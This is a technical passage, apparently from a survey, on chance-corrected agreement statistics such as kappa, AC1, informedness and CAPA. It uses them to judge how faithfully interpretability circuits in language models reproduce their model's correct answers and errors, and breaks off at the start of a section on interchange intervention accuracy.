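So AC1 estimates Gwet's target well at extreme prevalences if his model holds. The weak point is the assumption that a lopsided split of answers is a sign of knowledge. Two raters who say yes to nearly everything out of habit produce the same split, and AC1 gives them a high score. Gwet also showed that AC1 is less biased than its competitors, but Vach and Gerke point out that he measured bias against the target from his own model. They are not surprised that AC1, which was built for that target, comes closest to it.

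### Why comparisons of coefficients disagree

Attempts to settle the dispute by testing many coefficients have run into the same difficulty. Silveira and Siqueira (2022), in *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, computed ten coefficients for all 1,028,789 possible two-by-two tables with totals from 1 to 68. They ranked Holley and Guilford's G first, which equals S for yes-or-no answers, and AC1 a close second. But they judged the coefficients partly by whether the values matched an intuitive reading of sample tables. S will look intuitive to anyone who takes agreement to mean matching answers, because it is the share of matches on a different scale. Critics have long complained that S therefore doesn't correct for chance at all.

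Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer Bangdiwala's B, which is (a² + d²) / Pe with Cohen's Pe. B stays high in the tables that make kappa low, reaching 0.82 where kappa is 0.32. But it does not give unrelated answers a fixed score of zero. Two sources that answer by tossing fair coins get 0.25, and the score for unrelated answers rises as one answer becomes more common.

Tian and colleagues describe two earlier simulation studies that reached opposite conclusions. Xu and Lorber ranked the coefficients by three qualitative criteria and chose G, followed by AC1. Grant, Button and Snook compared them with d-prime, a measure of how well raters detect whether a trait is present, and chose kappa and the phi coefficient, a correlation between yes-or-no answers. It makes sense that coefficients sensitive to association do well on a test of detection. These studies help researchers who already know what they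 want to measure, but they can't show which definition of chance is correct.

### Chance as a model

In *Multi-Label Agreement*, Menzner and Leidner (2026) restate the point behind the dispute, that researchers never observe the baseline Pe but derive it from a model of how answers would arise without the agreement they are interested in. A coefficient of zero therefore has a different meaning under each model.

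Menzner and Leidner give two examples to show that whether agreement on absent labels should count depends on the task. Suppose people label the animals in the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. They may disagree about the rabbit and duck labels, but they will all agree that the drawing contains no horse. Adding horses, cows and sheep to the list of labels raises their agreement without making the rabbit and duck labels any more reliable. Aircraft engineers with a checklist of possible defects also leave most boxes empty, but confirming that a defect is absent is part of their job, so their agreement on empty boxes should count.

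No formula can distinguish these cases from the counts alone. Menzner and Leidner therefore advise researchers to choose their main model before they see the results, and to report the raw agreement, how common each label is, and at least one coefficient with a different baseline. A researcher who hasn't chosen in advance and has cells of 90, 4, 4 and 2 could report whichever of 0.29, 0.84 or 0.91 best fits the result they wanted.

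The baseline also affects how several coefficients combine. Researchers can average the kappas for each label, or they can average Po and Pe first and apply the formula once. Menzner and Leidner prove that averaging first gives a weighted mean of the separate coefficients, with 1 − Pe as the weights. This is the same relation as between a ratio of sums and a mean of ratios for circuit scores. For the two tables with 92% agreement, the mean of the kappas is 0.57. Averaging Po and Pe first gives

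(0.92 − 0.694) / (1 − 0.694) = 0.74

because the balanced table gets 82% of the weight. Moons and Vandervieren cite simulations by de Vries and colleagues (2008) in which this pooled kappa was nearly always closer to the true value than the mean of separate kappas, especially when Pe was 0.6 or higher. The cost is that labels on which one answer dominates barely count. With S, every label has the same weight, and with AC1 the lopsided labels count for more than the balanced ones.

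## Agreement scores when one answer dominates

Researchers usually look for circuits behind tasks that the model nearly always gets right. GPT-2 small gives the right name on about 99% of IOI prompts, so any circuit that usually gives the right name will agree with it on nearly all of them. A low kappa here may reflect a real failure of the circuit or only how lopsided the answers are.

### Agreement on successes and on errors

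Zhang and colleagues measured agreement separately on the model's correct answers and its errors. For the errors, they required a circuit to reproduce the model's exact wrong answer, so either the right answer or a different wrong answer counted as a disagreement.

They tested circuits on IOI, docstring completion and six model-task pairs from Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. On IOI, GPT-2 small got 884 of 100,000 prompts wrong. They ran the circuits on all 884 and on 10,000 of the other prompts, then weighted the results to represent the full set. In the docstring task, a four-layer model chooses among 14 argument names and gets 3,536 of 10,000 prompts wrong.

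The table gives their results under mean ablation. ACDC is a search method that removes edges one at a time as long as the model's output barely changes.

| Task and circuit | Size | Normalized score | Agreement where the model is right | Agreement where the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, published | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| IOI, ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
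| IOI, EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| IOI, Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| Docstring, published | 8 heads | 1.017 | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| Docstring, ACDC | 129 edges | 0.729 | 67.7% | 53.3% |
| Docstring, ACDC | 52 edges | 0.990 | 74.8% | 37.2% |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | 500 edges | 0.651 | 65.6% | 69.4% |

The normalized score predicts the last column poorly. On the docstring task, the circuit with the lowest score reproduces the most errors. The published docstring circuit has a nearly perfect score of 1.017 but agrees with the model on only about 62% of all prompts, so raw agreement is enough to reveal the problem. Raw agreement isn't enough on IOI because errors make up only 0.9% of the prompts, so a circuit that reproduced none of them would lose less than one percentage point of overall agreement.

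### Kappa for the IOI circuit

Zhang and colleagues do not report kappa, but their rates are enough to approximate it. For the published circuit, the rates are 99.5% of 99,116 correct answers and 15.2% of 884 errors, which give this table.

| | Circuit right | Circuit wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 98,620 | 496 |
| Model wrong | 750 | 134 |

The two agree on 98,754 prompts, or 98.8%. The model is wrong on 884 prompts and the circuit on 630, so if their errors were independent, they would agree on 98.5% anyway. That gives

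kappa = (0.9875 − 0.9850) / (1 − 0.9850) = 0.17

PABAK is 0.98 and AC1 is 0.99. Anyone who prefers these coefficients because they resist kappa's paradoxes would conclude that the circuit matches the model almost perfectly.

Two comparisons show why that would be a mistake. One is the rule "give the name that occurs once", which is always right. The other is a hypothetical circuit that matches 98.75% of the model's correct answers and 98.75% of its errors.

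| Compared with GPT-2 small | Errors reproduced | Agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0% | 99.1% | 0 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Published circuit | 15.2% | 98.8% | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Imaginary circuit | 98.75% | 98.8% | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

PABAK and AC1 are the same to two decimals in all three rows. To three decimals, both are higher for the rule than for the published circuit. Only kappa reflects the difference in how many of the model's errors the rule and the circuit reproduce.

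Kappa also changes the ranking of the real circuits. EAP-IG's circuit has an overall agreement of 98.6%, slightly lower than the published circuit's, but its kappa is 0.34. The ACDC and Edge Pruning circuits have kappas of 0.04 and 0.06.

### The same circuit on a balanced test set

Critics of kappa would say that 0.17 is low because errors are rare. To check this, suppose that the model were wrong on half of the prompts and that the circuit's two agreement rates stayed the same. Chance agreement is then 50% whatever the circuit does, and

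kappa = agreement on correct answers + agreement on errors − 1

For the published circuit, this is 0.995 + 0.152 − 1 = 0.15, so rarity doesn't explain its low kappa. Rarity does lower the imaginary circuit's kappa, since its score would rise from 0.58 to 0.98.

PABAK is meant to remove the effect of prevalence, but it gives 0.98 for both circuits. It averages the two kinds of agreement in the table, which is harmless only if the circuit does equally well on the model's correct answers and on its errors. The published IOI circuit does far worse on one group than the other. The raters in Gwet's argument against kappa were equally accurate on yes and no cases, so prevalence alone lowered their kappa.

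The balanced kappa is useful for tasks with two possible answers because it doesn't depend on how many errors the test set contains and is zero if the circuit's errors are unrelated to the model's. Error agreement alone has no fixed chance level. On IOI, a circuit that picks between the two names at random would reproduce half of the model's errors. With 14 possible answers, a random guess would rarely match the model's wrong answer, so the published docstring circuit's 35.8% is further above chance than it would be on IOI.

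### Why the circuits miss errors

Circuits can reproduce a model's errors less often than its correct answers even when the prompts used to find them include many errors. Gemma-2 2B answered 38.4% of these prompts incorrectly on ARC's harder questions, yet a circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct answers and 54.4% of its errors. A shortage of errors may still contribute to the gap on IOI, where the model erred on only 135 of the 13,000 prompts that Zhang and colleagues used to find circuits.

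They also repeated the ACDC search on IOI with half of the total weight on errors. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, and agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. If errors were as rare as in the IOI test set, kappa would fall from 0.06 to 0.05, because the drop in agreement on correct answers affects over 99% of the prompts. On a balanced test set, kappa would rise from 0.08 to 0.28. Readers therefore need both agreement rates, not just a single kappa, to judge whether the new circuit is better.

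Another explanation is that models tend to make errors on close calls, where a small disturbance can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this by pairing each error with a correct answer whose margin was within 0.1 logits of the error's. For Llama-3.1 8B on ARC's harder questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges agreed with 80.0% of all correct answers and 54.9% of errors, but only 46.7% of the matched correct answers. The apparent bias towards correct answers in this case therefore came from the difference in margins.

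On IOI, matching made much less difference. It retained 805 of the 884 errors, and the published circuit agreed with GPT-2 small on 94.9% of the matched correct answers and 14.8% of the errors. If ablation had only randomized the answers on close calls, both rates would have moved towards 50%. Instead, the circuit usually gives the right name in both groups, which suggests that it lacks something that pushes GPT-2 small towards the wrong one.

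Zhang and colleagues found part of what the circuit was missing. They used 63 rules to restore the outputs of selected attention heads at particular text positions, then tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts. Agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, a much larger increase than random additions produced, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 points. Overall agreement rose only from 98.6% to 98.7%, but kappa rose from 0.14 to 0.50.

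Some of the restored heads carry information about the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced that information with the equivalent from a sentence about a snack, the circuit again gave the right name on 107 of the 137 errors it had newly reproduced. The original circuit's low kappa was therefore a sign that it had left out some of the computation.

### When the model makes only a handful of errors

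Kappa is much less informative when the rare group is tiny. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, and the model and the circuit each get five wrong.

| Errors in common | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 99.4% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 99.6% | 0.60 |

With only five model errors, each one the circuit reproduces adds 0.20 to its rate of reproduced errors. If it reproduces two of the five, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 5% to 85%. The published IOI circuit reproduces 134 of 884 errors, which gives an interval of about 13% to 18%. Zhang and colleagues left out an addition task and a synthetic multiple-choice task because the models made only seven and five errors on them, respectively.

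Estimating error agreement to within ten percentage points takes about 100 errors, or about 11,000 IOI prompts. Geng and colleagues used 100 test prompts per task in their study of misranked circuits. At the error rate that Zhang and colleagues measured, 100 IOI prompts would contain about one error, with a 41% chance of none. The published circuit's 99% agreement in Geng and colleagues' study is therefore almost no evidence about error agreement.

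Researchers can collect errors with little compute if they run the intact model on many prompts, then test circuits on all the prompts the model gets wrong and a sample of the rest. They then have to weight the results. Without weights, the 10,884 prompts on which Zhang and colleagues ran their circuits would give the published circuit a kappa of 0.23 instead of 0.17.

A damaged circuit can still have high raw agreement with its model. In one small model studied by Geng and colleagues, the circuit gave the model's answer 90.2% of the time even after they replaced 75% of its edges. In eight of the other small models, the figure was between 3% and 11%. A task where one answer is very common would produce this pattern, though they don't give the cause. The unedited circuit's 97.3% agreement is only 0.73 when rescaled so that 90.2% counts as zero.

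### A narrow range between chance and perfect agreement

As one answer comes to dominate, the agreement expected by chance approaches 1, so the range between chance and perfect agreement shrinks. The range of a continuous score shrinks in the same way when its floor is close to its ceiling. On IOI, the range for agreement is only 1.5 percentage points, so 1.2 points of disagreement lower kappa by 0.83.

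Wu and colleagues regarded the extreme unfaithfulness of some single prompts as an artefact of such a narrow range. The IOI circuit's kappa remains low even on a balanced test set, which widens the range to 50 points, so the low kappa is harder to attribute to how rarely the circuit and the model disagree. Researchers can't widen the range for a single prompt in this way.

Kappa also can't reach extreme values when errors are rare. The number of disagreements is at most the model's errors plus the circuit's, and independent errors would produce almost that many. Kappa therefore stays between roughly 0 and 1, and is close to

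2 × shared errors / (model's errors + circuit's errors)

For the published circuit, this is 268 / 1,514, or 0.18. Cicchetti and Feinstein recommended reporting this measure, the agreement on the rare answer. In these conditions, kappa effectively measures agreement on the rare answer alone, and its precision depends on how many rare answers the test contains.

### Comparing the errors of two circuits

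Kappa can also compare two systems by whether they get the same questions right. *HumanVQA* (2026) uses it to compare AI models with people answering questions about images. For each model, it also simulates 100 responders with the same accuracy but randomly placed errors, which shows how much agreement accuracy alone would produce. The best models reached a kappa of about 0.4 with the human consensus. In the two conditions where participants set their own pace, individual participants reached 0.51 and 0.63 with the other participants, so even a person would fall well short of 1.

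Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, compared circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small after varying seven choices in the search, such as ablation type and metric. Larger circuits agreed more often on which prompts they got right, with raw agreement rising from 52% to 92%. But their accuracy also rose, from 51% to 95%, and two unrelated circuits with 95% accuracy would agree on about 90% of prompts by chance. Kappa stayed between 0.016 and 0.047 at every size. It was near zero even for circuits right only about half the time, so the rarity of errors does not explain the low values.

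Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) concluded nearly the opposite for a task where models copy a repeated sequence. Searching for circuits using common words and then rare words gave them different sets of edges. But edges found only with one kind of word also helped with the others, and in the four larger models a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. These tests measure accuracy, and two equally accurate circuits can fail on different prompts. They also found that internal representations could be swapped between common and rare words, which is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism. The two results concern different tasks, so both could be correct.

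### Overlap between two sets of edges

Researchers often ask whether two searches found the same circuit. Each edge of the model is either in a circuit or not, so comparing two circuits again gives a two-by-two table, with most edges in neither circuit. Suppose a model has 32,000 edges, close to the 32,491 in GPT-2 small, and two 320-edge circuits share 160 edges.

| | In circuit B | Not in circuit B |
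|---|---|---|
| In circuit A | 160 | 160 |
| Not in circuit A | 160 | 31,520 |

The circuits agree on 99% of the edges, but two circuits of these sizes with no edges in common would agree on 98%. Kappa is 0.49. The usual measure of overlap, the Jaccard index, is the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in at least one of the circuits. Here it is 160 / 480, or 0.33.

For two circuits of k edges each, in a model with N edges, random selection would give k²/N shared edges on average, or 3.2 here. Kappa then takes a familiar form:

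kappa = (shared − k²/N) / (k − k²/N) = (160 − 3.2) / (320 − 3.2) = 0.49

This score is normalized so that random overlap is the floor and complete overlap is the ceiling. In *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, Kuncheva proposed an index for machine learning that also corrects the size of the intersection for chance.

The Jaccard index ignores edges that are absent from both circuits, so their number can't inflate it. Its chance value is about k / (2N − k), or 0.005 in the example, and correcting for that only lowers the index from 0.333 to 0.330. Because the chance value is so low, even a small overlap exceeds it. The pairs of circuits that Mahale compared had a mean Jaccard index of 0.14, about 45 times the chance value for a circuit of median size, but a median of only 0.04.

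Reporting overlap as a multiple of chance can mislead. In *Circuit Condensation*, circuits from different random seeds had a median Jaccard index of 0.53 on IOI and 0.76 on docstring completion. These were 205 and 45 times the overlap expected by chance, so the IOI circuits look more consistent even though they overlap less. Identical circuits would have scored about 390 on IOI and about 60 on docstrings, because chance overlap was lower on IOI.

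The correction also depends on which edges count as available. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) examined 330 circuits for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. If two circuits of 200 edges share 100, kappa is 0.50 when the pool is all 32,491 edges, because random selection would give about one shared edge. Kappa falls to 0.12 when the pool is the 464 edges, because random selection would then give about 86.

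The full pool suits a test of whether the searches find the same edges more often than random selection would. The small pool suits a test of whether two circuits overlap more than the method's general preference for certain edges would produce. Menzner and Leidner describe the same choice for labels that nobody would ever apply, and it can't be made from the counts alone.

A random baseline can account for such preferences by drawing high-scoring edges more often. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, use such a baseline for small transformers that predict steps in formal proofs. They compared circuits from an ordinary model with those from one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero. The overlap between groups of connections was low, and sometimes close to the baseline.

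The overlap between the models' top ten attention heads was much higher, but many heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule determined which of them entered the top ten. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. A baseline that draws heads uniformly would not have revealed this, because it doesn't apply the same tie-breaking rule to both models.

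## Agreement scores when the intervention shifts the answers

Under mean ablation, the published IOI circuit gives the wrong name on about 630 of 100,000 prompts, close to GPT-2 small's 884. Under resample ablation, the same 26 heads give the wrong name on about 9,080. Kappa's estimate of chance agreement depends on how often the circuit errs, so the raw agreement that gives a kappa of zero falls from 98.5% to 90.2%.

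### How a one-sided shift can raise kappa

Ablation can move a circuit's marginals away from the model's, and this can raise kappa, as in Feinstein and Cicchetti's second paradox. Suppose a model answers "is" on 60% of prompts and "are" on the rest, and two circuits each agree with it on 80% of all prompts.

| | Both "is" | Model "is", circuit "are" | Model "are", circuit "is" | Both "are" | Chance agreement | Kappa |
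|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit A | 50% | 10% | 10% | 30% | 52% | 0.58 |
| Circuit B | 40% | 20% | 0% | 40% | 48% | 0.62 |

Circuit A outputs "is" as often as the model does. Circuit B outputs "are" more often than the model does, because all its mistakes replace "is" with "are", but it has a higher kappa than Circuit A.

The proportions come from *On Marginal Dependencies of the 2 × 2 Kappa*, which applies them to human observers. The paper also proves that, for a given level of agreement below 100%, kappa is lowest when both sources have the same majority answer, higher when one source's answers are evenly split, and highest when their majority answers differ. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) covers tasks with several categories.

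According to the article on 2 × 2 tables, human observers rarely favor opposite answers, because researchers use experts or train novices. Ablated networks have no such safeguard, and replacement values from prompts with the opposite answer can push a circuit steadily towards that answer.

### The IOI circuit under two ablations

For resample ablation, Zhang and colleagues took each replacement value from a single prompt with three different names. The circuit then matched 91.2% of the model's correct answers and 40.6% of its errors. Over 100,000 prompts, these rates give the following table.

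| | Circuit right | Circuit wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 90,394 | 8,722 |
| Model wrong | 525 | 359 |

The two agree on 90.8% of prompts, and independent errors would give 90.2%, so

kappa = (0.9075 − 0.9020) / (1 − 0.9020) = 0.06

Under mean ablation, kappa was 0.17. Now add the two agreement rates and subtract one:

0.912 + 0.406 − 1 = 0.32

This is the kappa for a balanced test set, also called informedness, and it was 0.15 under mean ablation.

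Kappa is three times as high under mean ablation (approximate 95% interval 0.14–0.20) as under resample ablation (0.05–0.06), but informedness is twice as high under resample ablation (0.28–0.35) as under mean ablation (0.12–0.17). Sampling noise is too small to explain these differences.

The other three IOI circuits that Zhang and colleagues tested show the same pattern, though the difference in informedness for Edge Pruning is within the noise.

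| Circuit | Kappa, mean | Kappa, resample | Informedness, mean | Informedness, resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| ACDC | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| EAP-IG | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Within each ablation, the two measures rank the four circuits in the same order. But which ablation makes a given circuit look more faithful depends on the measure.

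### What each measure rewards

Powers (2012), in *The Problem with Kappa*, shows that kappa and informedness have the same numerator. Let u be the model's error rate, v the circuit's, and s the share of prompts that both get wrong. Then

kappa = 2(s − uv) / [u(1 − v) + v(1 − u)]

informedness = (s − uv) / [u(1 − u)]

The numerator, s − uv, is the excess of shared errors over chance. It is about twice as large under resample ablation (0.28% of prompts, compared with 0.13%), but kappa's denominator includes the circuit's error rate and grows more than sixfold. The denominator of informedness depends only on the model, so all circuits tested on the same prompts are scored on the same scale.

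Switching from mean to resample ablation makes the circuit reproduce 225 more of the model's errors. It also makes the circuit fail on 8,226 more prompts that the model gets right, or about 37 for each additional error reproduced. Informedness weights one model error as much as 112 correct answers, because correct answers are 112 times as common. Since 37 is less than 112, the switch raises informedness, but it lowers kappa.

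Kappa suits a researcher who wants to use the circuit in place of the model on ordinary prompts. When the circuit errs under mean ablation, the model also errs 21% of the time. Under resample ablation the figure is only 4%, so the circuit's mistakes are of little use for predicting the model's.

Informedness is easier to defend if the researcher starts from known errors and asks whether the circuit contains what produces them. Powers prefers it whenever one source is the reference and the other is a prediction. His example is a system that determines the right answer in 15% of cases and guesses in the rest, on data where 80% of cases are positive. If 80% of its guesses are positive, kappa and informedness are both 0.15. If only 20% are, kappa drops to 0.08 but informedness stays at 0.15.

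A circuit is meant to explain its model, so the model is a natural reference when the two are compared. When two circuits are compared with each other, neither is the natural reference, and Powers recommends the phi coefficient for such cases. Phi between the published circuit and the model is 0.17 under mean ablation and 0.10 under resample ablation. Kappa is also higher under mean ablation.

### Dividing by the largest possible kappa

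When two sources give an answer at different rates, their rate of agreement on it can't exceed the lower of the two. Adding these lower rates across all answers gives the highest possible agreement, a bound that *A Linear Relationship between Correlation and Cohen's Kappa for Binary Data* (2024) traces to Cohen's 1960 paper. Substituting this bound for the observed agreement gives the largest kappa that the marginals allow.

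Under resample ablation, the smaller rates are 90.9% for right answers and 0.9% for wrong ones, which add up to 91.8%. The largest kappa is therefore

(0.918 − 0.902) / (1 − 0.902) = 0.16

The lowest possible agreement is 90.0%, so kappa could only have been between −0.02 and 0.16. Under mean ablation, it could have reached 0.83.

According to Silveira and Siqueira, Cohen's advice to divide kappa by this maximum has been largely forgotten. *Min-Mid-Max Scaling, Limits of Agreement, and Agreement Score* (Safak, 2020) also derives the lower limit, so researchers can rescale kappa between the two. For the IOI circuit, dividing by the maximum gives 0.17 / 0.83 = 0.21 under mean ablation and 0.057 / 0.164 = 0.35 under resample ablation, which reverses their ranking.

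These two figures answer different questions. If the circuit makes more errors than the model, the quotient is the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduces, corrected for chance:

(0.406 − 0.091) / (1 − 0.091) = 0.35

If the circuit makes fewer errors than the model, the quotient is the share of the circuit's errors that the model also makes, again corrected for chance:

(0.213 − 0.009) / (1 − 0.009) = 0.21

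Optimal ablation shows how misleading this can be. It preserves nearly all of the model's correct answers, but the circuit reproduces only 10.0% of the errors, the lowest share of any ablation. Kappa is about 0.17 and informedness 0.10. Yet optimal ablation gets the highest quotient, between 0.5 and 1, because the circuit makes so few errors of its own. The published rates are too rounded to narrow the range.

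The quotient is defensible if a researcher wants to ignore error rates and ask only whether the smaller set of errors lies inside the larger one. Dividing informedness or phi by its own maximum would also give 0.21 and 0.35, because each differs from kappa only by a factor that the marginals fix. Warrens studied a family of such coefficients.

### Error consistency

The same difficulty arises when researchers compare image classifiers with people. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced error consistency in *Beyond accuracy*. It is kappa applied to whether each of two systems gets an item right. They found that neural networks tended to fail on the same images as each other, but the overlap between their errors and people's was little above chance.

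With only two possible answers, as on IOI, error consistency is the same as the kappa calculated above. On the docstring task, it would count two different wrong names as agreement.

Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that kappa "corrects for accuracy but is not independent from it". If two accuracies differ by d, the systems can agree on at most 1 − d of the items. From this, *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives a limit that depends only on the gap:

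kappa ≤ (1 − d)² / (1 + d²)

Under resample ablation, the gap between the IOI circuit and GPT-2 small is 8.2 percentage points, so this limit is 0.84, but the actual maximum is 0.16. Two systems can reach the general limit only if one's accuracy is as far above 50% as the other's is below it. Both then make many errors, which can overlap. When errors are rare, the maximum depends on the ratio of the two error counts, which is about ten to one here.

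Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, separate the effect of mismatched accuracies from the effect of copying. They model a second system that copies the first one's result on a share p of the items and succeeds at random on the others, at its own rate. Kappa then equals p times a factor that depends on the two systems' accuracies.

This p is informedness. If the circuit errs at rate g when it isn't copying, it matches p + (1 − p)(1 − g) of the model's correct answers and p + (1 − p)g of its errors, and the two add up to 1 + p. For the IOI circuit, the formula gives

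mean ablation: 0.147 × 1.17 = 0.17

resample ablation: 0.318 × 0.18 = 0.06

The mismatch factor therefore accounts for the whole reversal. It equals 1 if the reference is right on half of the items, and Klein and colleagues strongly recommend designing tests that way. This is hard to arrange with human participants, but researchers can easily do it with a language model by running it on many prompts and then selecting or weighting the test set.

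Klein and colleagues also calculate confidence intervals with the bootstrap. They draw a new set of the same size from the test items, with replacement, and recompute kappa. They repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. In simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items. When they reanalyzed a comparison of 52 vision models with people, every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbors in the ranking, although people were clearly more consistent with one another than with the models.

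They suggest using at least 1,000 items and an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%. GPT-2 small's accuracy on IOI is far above that limit, and it would make only about nine errors on 1,000 prompts. If one system makes no errors in a bootstrap sample, kappa is zero, or undefined if the other system also makes none. With one model error among 100 prompts, this would happen in 37% of the samples. Resampling the model's errors and correct answers separately avoids the problem, and Zhang and colleagues computed their intervals this way.

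### Noise on close calls

The copying model assumes that the circuit's other errors fall on prompts at random. But they are likely to fall on prompts where the model barely prefers one answer to another, which is also where the model makes most of its own errors. A noisy ablation can then reproduce many of the model's errors without preserving anything that caused them.

Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 IOI prompts are close calls and all 884 model errors are among them. A circuit that answers close calls by coin flip and all other prompts correctly would reproduce half of the errors. Its informedness would be 0.48 and its kappa 0.25, even though its answers on close calls are unrelated to the model's.

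Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers of similar margin. On these matched prompts, the published circuit reproduces 71.3% of correct answers and 40.0% of errors under resample ablation. Informedness is 0.11, compared with 0.10 under mean ablation. The apparent advantage of resample ablation nearly disappears, so that advantage probably comes from answers with small margins flipping.

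Repeated runs would give more direct evidence. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared vision models with the share of ten observers who recognized each silhouette, and used the observers' consistency with one another as a ceiling. Of 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the observers, but only four reached the ceiling. Researchers could run each IOI prompt ten times, with a different replacement prompt each time. If the ten runs fail on different IOI prompts, most of the errors come from the replacement values.

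A constant bias can also improve the scores. Zhang and colleagues took the published circuit under mean ablation, added a fixed amount to the logit of the repeated name, and tested the result on the same 26,000 prompts as the circuit with restored heads. Agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 20.4%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Informedness rose from 0.14 to 0.19 and kappa from 0.14 to 0.16, although the circuit contained no more of the model than before.

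The circuit with restored heads had 98.9% agreement on correct answers, the same as the biased one, but its informedness was 0.74 and its kappa was 0.50. Under resample ablation, restoring the heads raised agreement on errors from 40.9% to 60.9% and on correct answers from 91.4% to 97.7%. Informedness rose from 0.32 to 0.59 and kappa from 0.06 to 0.27. These improvements are consistent enough that the choice of measure hardly matters.

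### Using probabilities as well as answers

A drop from 51% to 49% confidence changes a model's answer but hardly changes its output probabilities. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) propose chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), a version of error consistency that accounts for this. They designed it to measure whether language models make similar mistakes on multiple-choice questions.

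To apply it to a circuit, let p(o) and q(o) be the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to option o, and let P and Q be the average probabilities they give to the right option. With n options per question,

observed = average over questions of Σ p(o) q(o)

chance = PQ + (1 − P)(1 − Q) / (n − 1)

CAPA = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

CAPA's observed term is the probability that the two systems' answers would match if each system sampled from its own distribution. The chance term assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. If there are two options and each system puts all its probability on one of them, CAPA reduces to error consistency, so the IOI circuit would again score 0.17 and 0.06.

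An exact copy of a model does not get a CAPA of 1 unless the model is certain of every answer, which makes CAPA awkward as a faithfulness score. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a model gives the right option a 90% probability on one question and 20% on another, and a second model gives it 70% and 40%. Their error consistency is 1 and their CAPA is 0.21, but the first model's CAPA with itself is only 0.49. If a model gave the right option an 80% probability on every two-option question, a perfect copy would score 0. Researchers who use CAPA for circuits should therefore report the model's score with itself and treat that as the ceiling.

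The floor still depends on the circuit's accuracy, and Goel and colleagues defend this. In their example, one pair of models has accuracies of 20% and 80%, the other pair has accuracies of 50% each, and both pairs agree on half of the questions. Kappa is 0.26 for the first pair and 0 for the second, while Scott's pi is 0 for both. They prefer Cohen's chance term because they take each model's accuracy as given.

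That is reasonable for models trained by different groups. But a circuit's accuracy results from the ablation, and a drop in accuracy is part of what the score should detect. Scott's pi counts the drop as disagreement, and is 0.17 for the IOI circuit under mean ablation and 0.02 under resample ablation.

For tasks with more than two answers, CAPA needs information that the two agreement rates don't provide. When the published docstring circuit fails to reproduce one of the model's errors, it may have given the right name or a different wrong one. Its CAPA under mean ablation, calculated from answers alone, could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.44, depending on how often each happens. Zhang and colleagues recommend also reporting how often the circuit is wrong on the model's errors, which would determine the value. Even then, the true chance level may be higher than CAPA assumes, since the model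 and the circuit probably both favor some of the 13 wrong names over others.

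## Floors for interchange interventions

An interchange intervention tests a proposed algorithm by swapping activations between two runs of a network. On many pairs of inputs, the algorithm predicts that the swap will leave the answer unchanged. An intervention that does nothing can therefore have a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Researchers usually report IIA without correcting for this, so a worthless explanation would score far above zero.

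### Distributed alignment search

The counterfactual answer is the algorithm's answer to the base input when one of its variables is set to the value it has on the source input. IIA is the share of pairs on which the network gives this answer after the corresponding swap. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2022) defines IIA over all ordered pairs of inputs, but researchers usually sample pairs.

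A variable may be spread over several neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a two-neuron network that computes *a* AND *b*. Its weights mix the two bits by rotating them 20 degrees. The network answers all four inputs correctly, but if researchers swap the first neuron as if it stored *a*, the swap fails on one of the 16 input pairs. If they undo the rotation before the swap and restore it afterwards, all 16 succeed.

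Distributed alignment search (DAS), which the same paper introduced, learns a suitable rotation. Let h be the vector of activations at one site in the network, such as one layer at one text position. The swap replaces the base vector with

h_base + P Pᵀ (h_source − h_base)

where the columns of P are k perpendicular directions of length 1. The vector takes its source value along these directions and keeps its base value along all others. DAS starts from random directions, performs the swap and computes the cross-entropy loss between the network's output and the counterfactual answer. Gradient descent then adjusts the directions, while the network and the algorithm stay fixed. Researchers choose k and the site, and often try several of each.

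Because this training pushes IIA up directly, DAS can reach high scores even in some untrained networks.

### Three ways to score 75%

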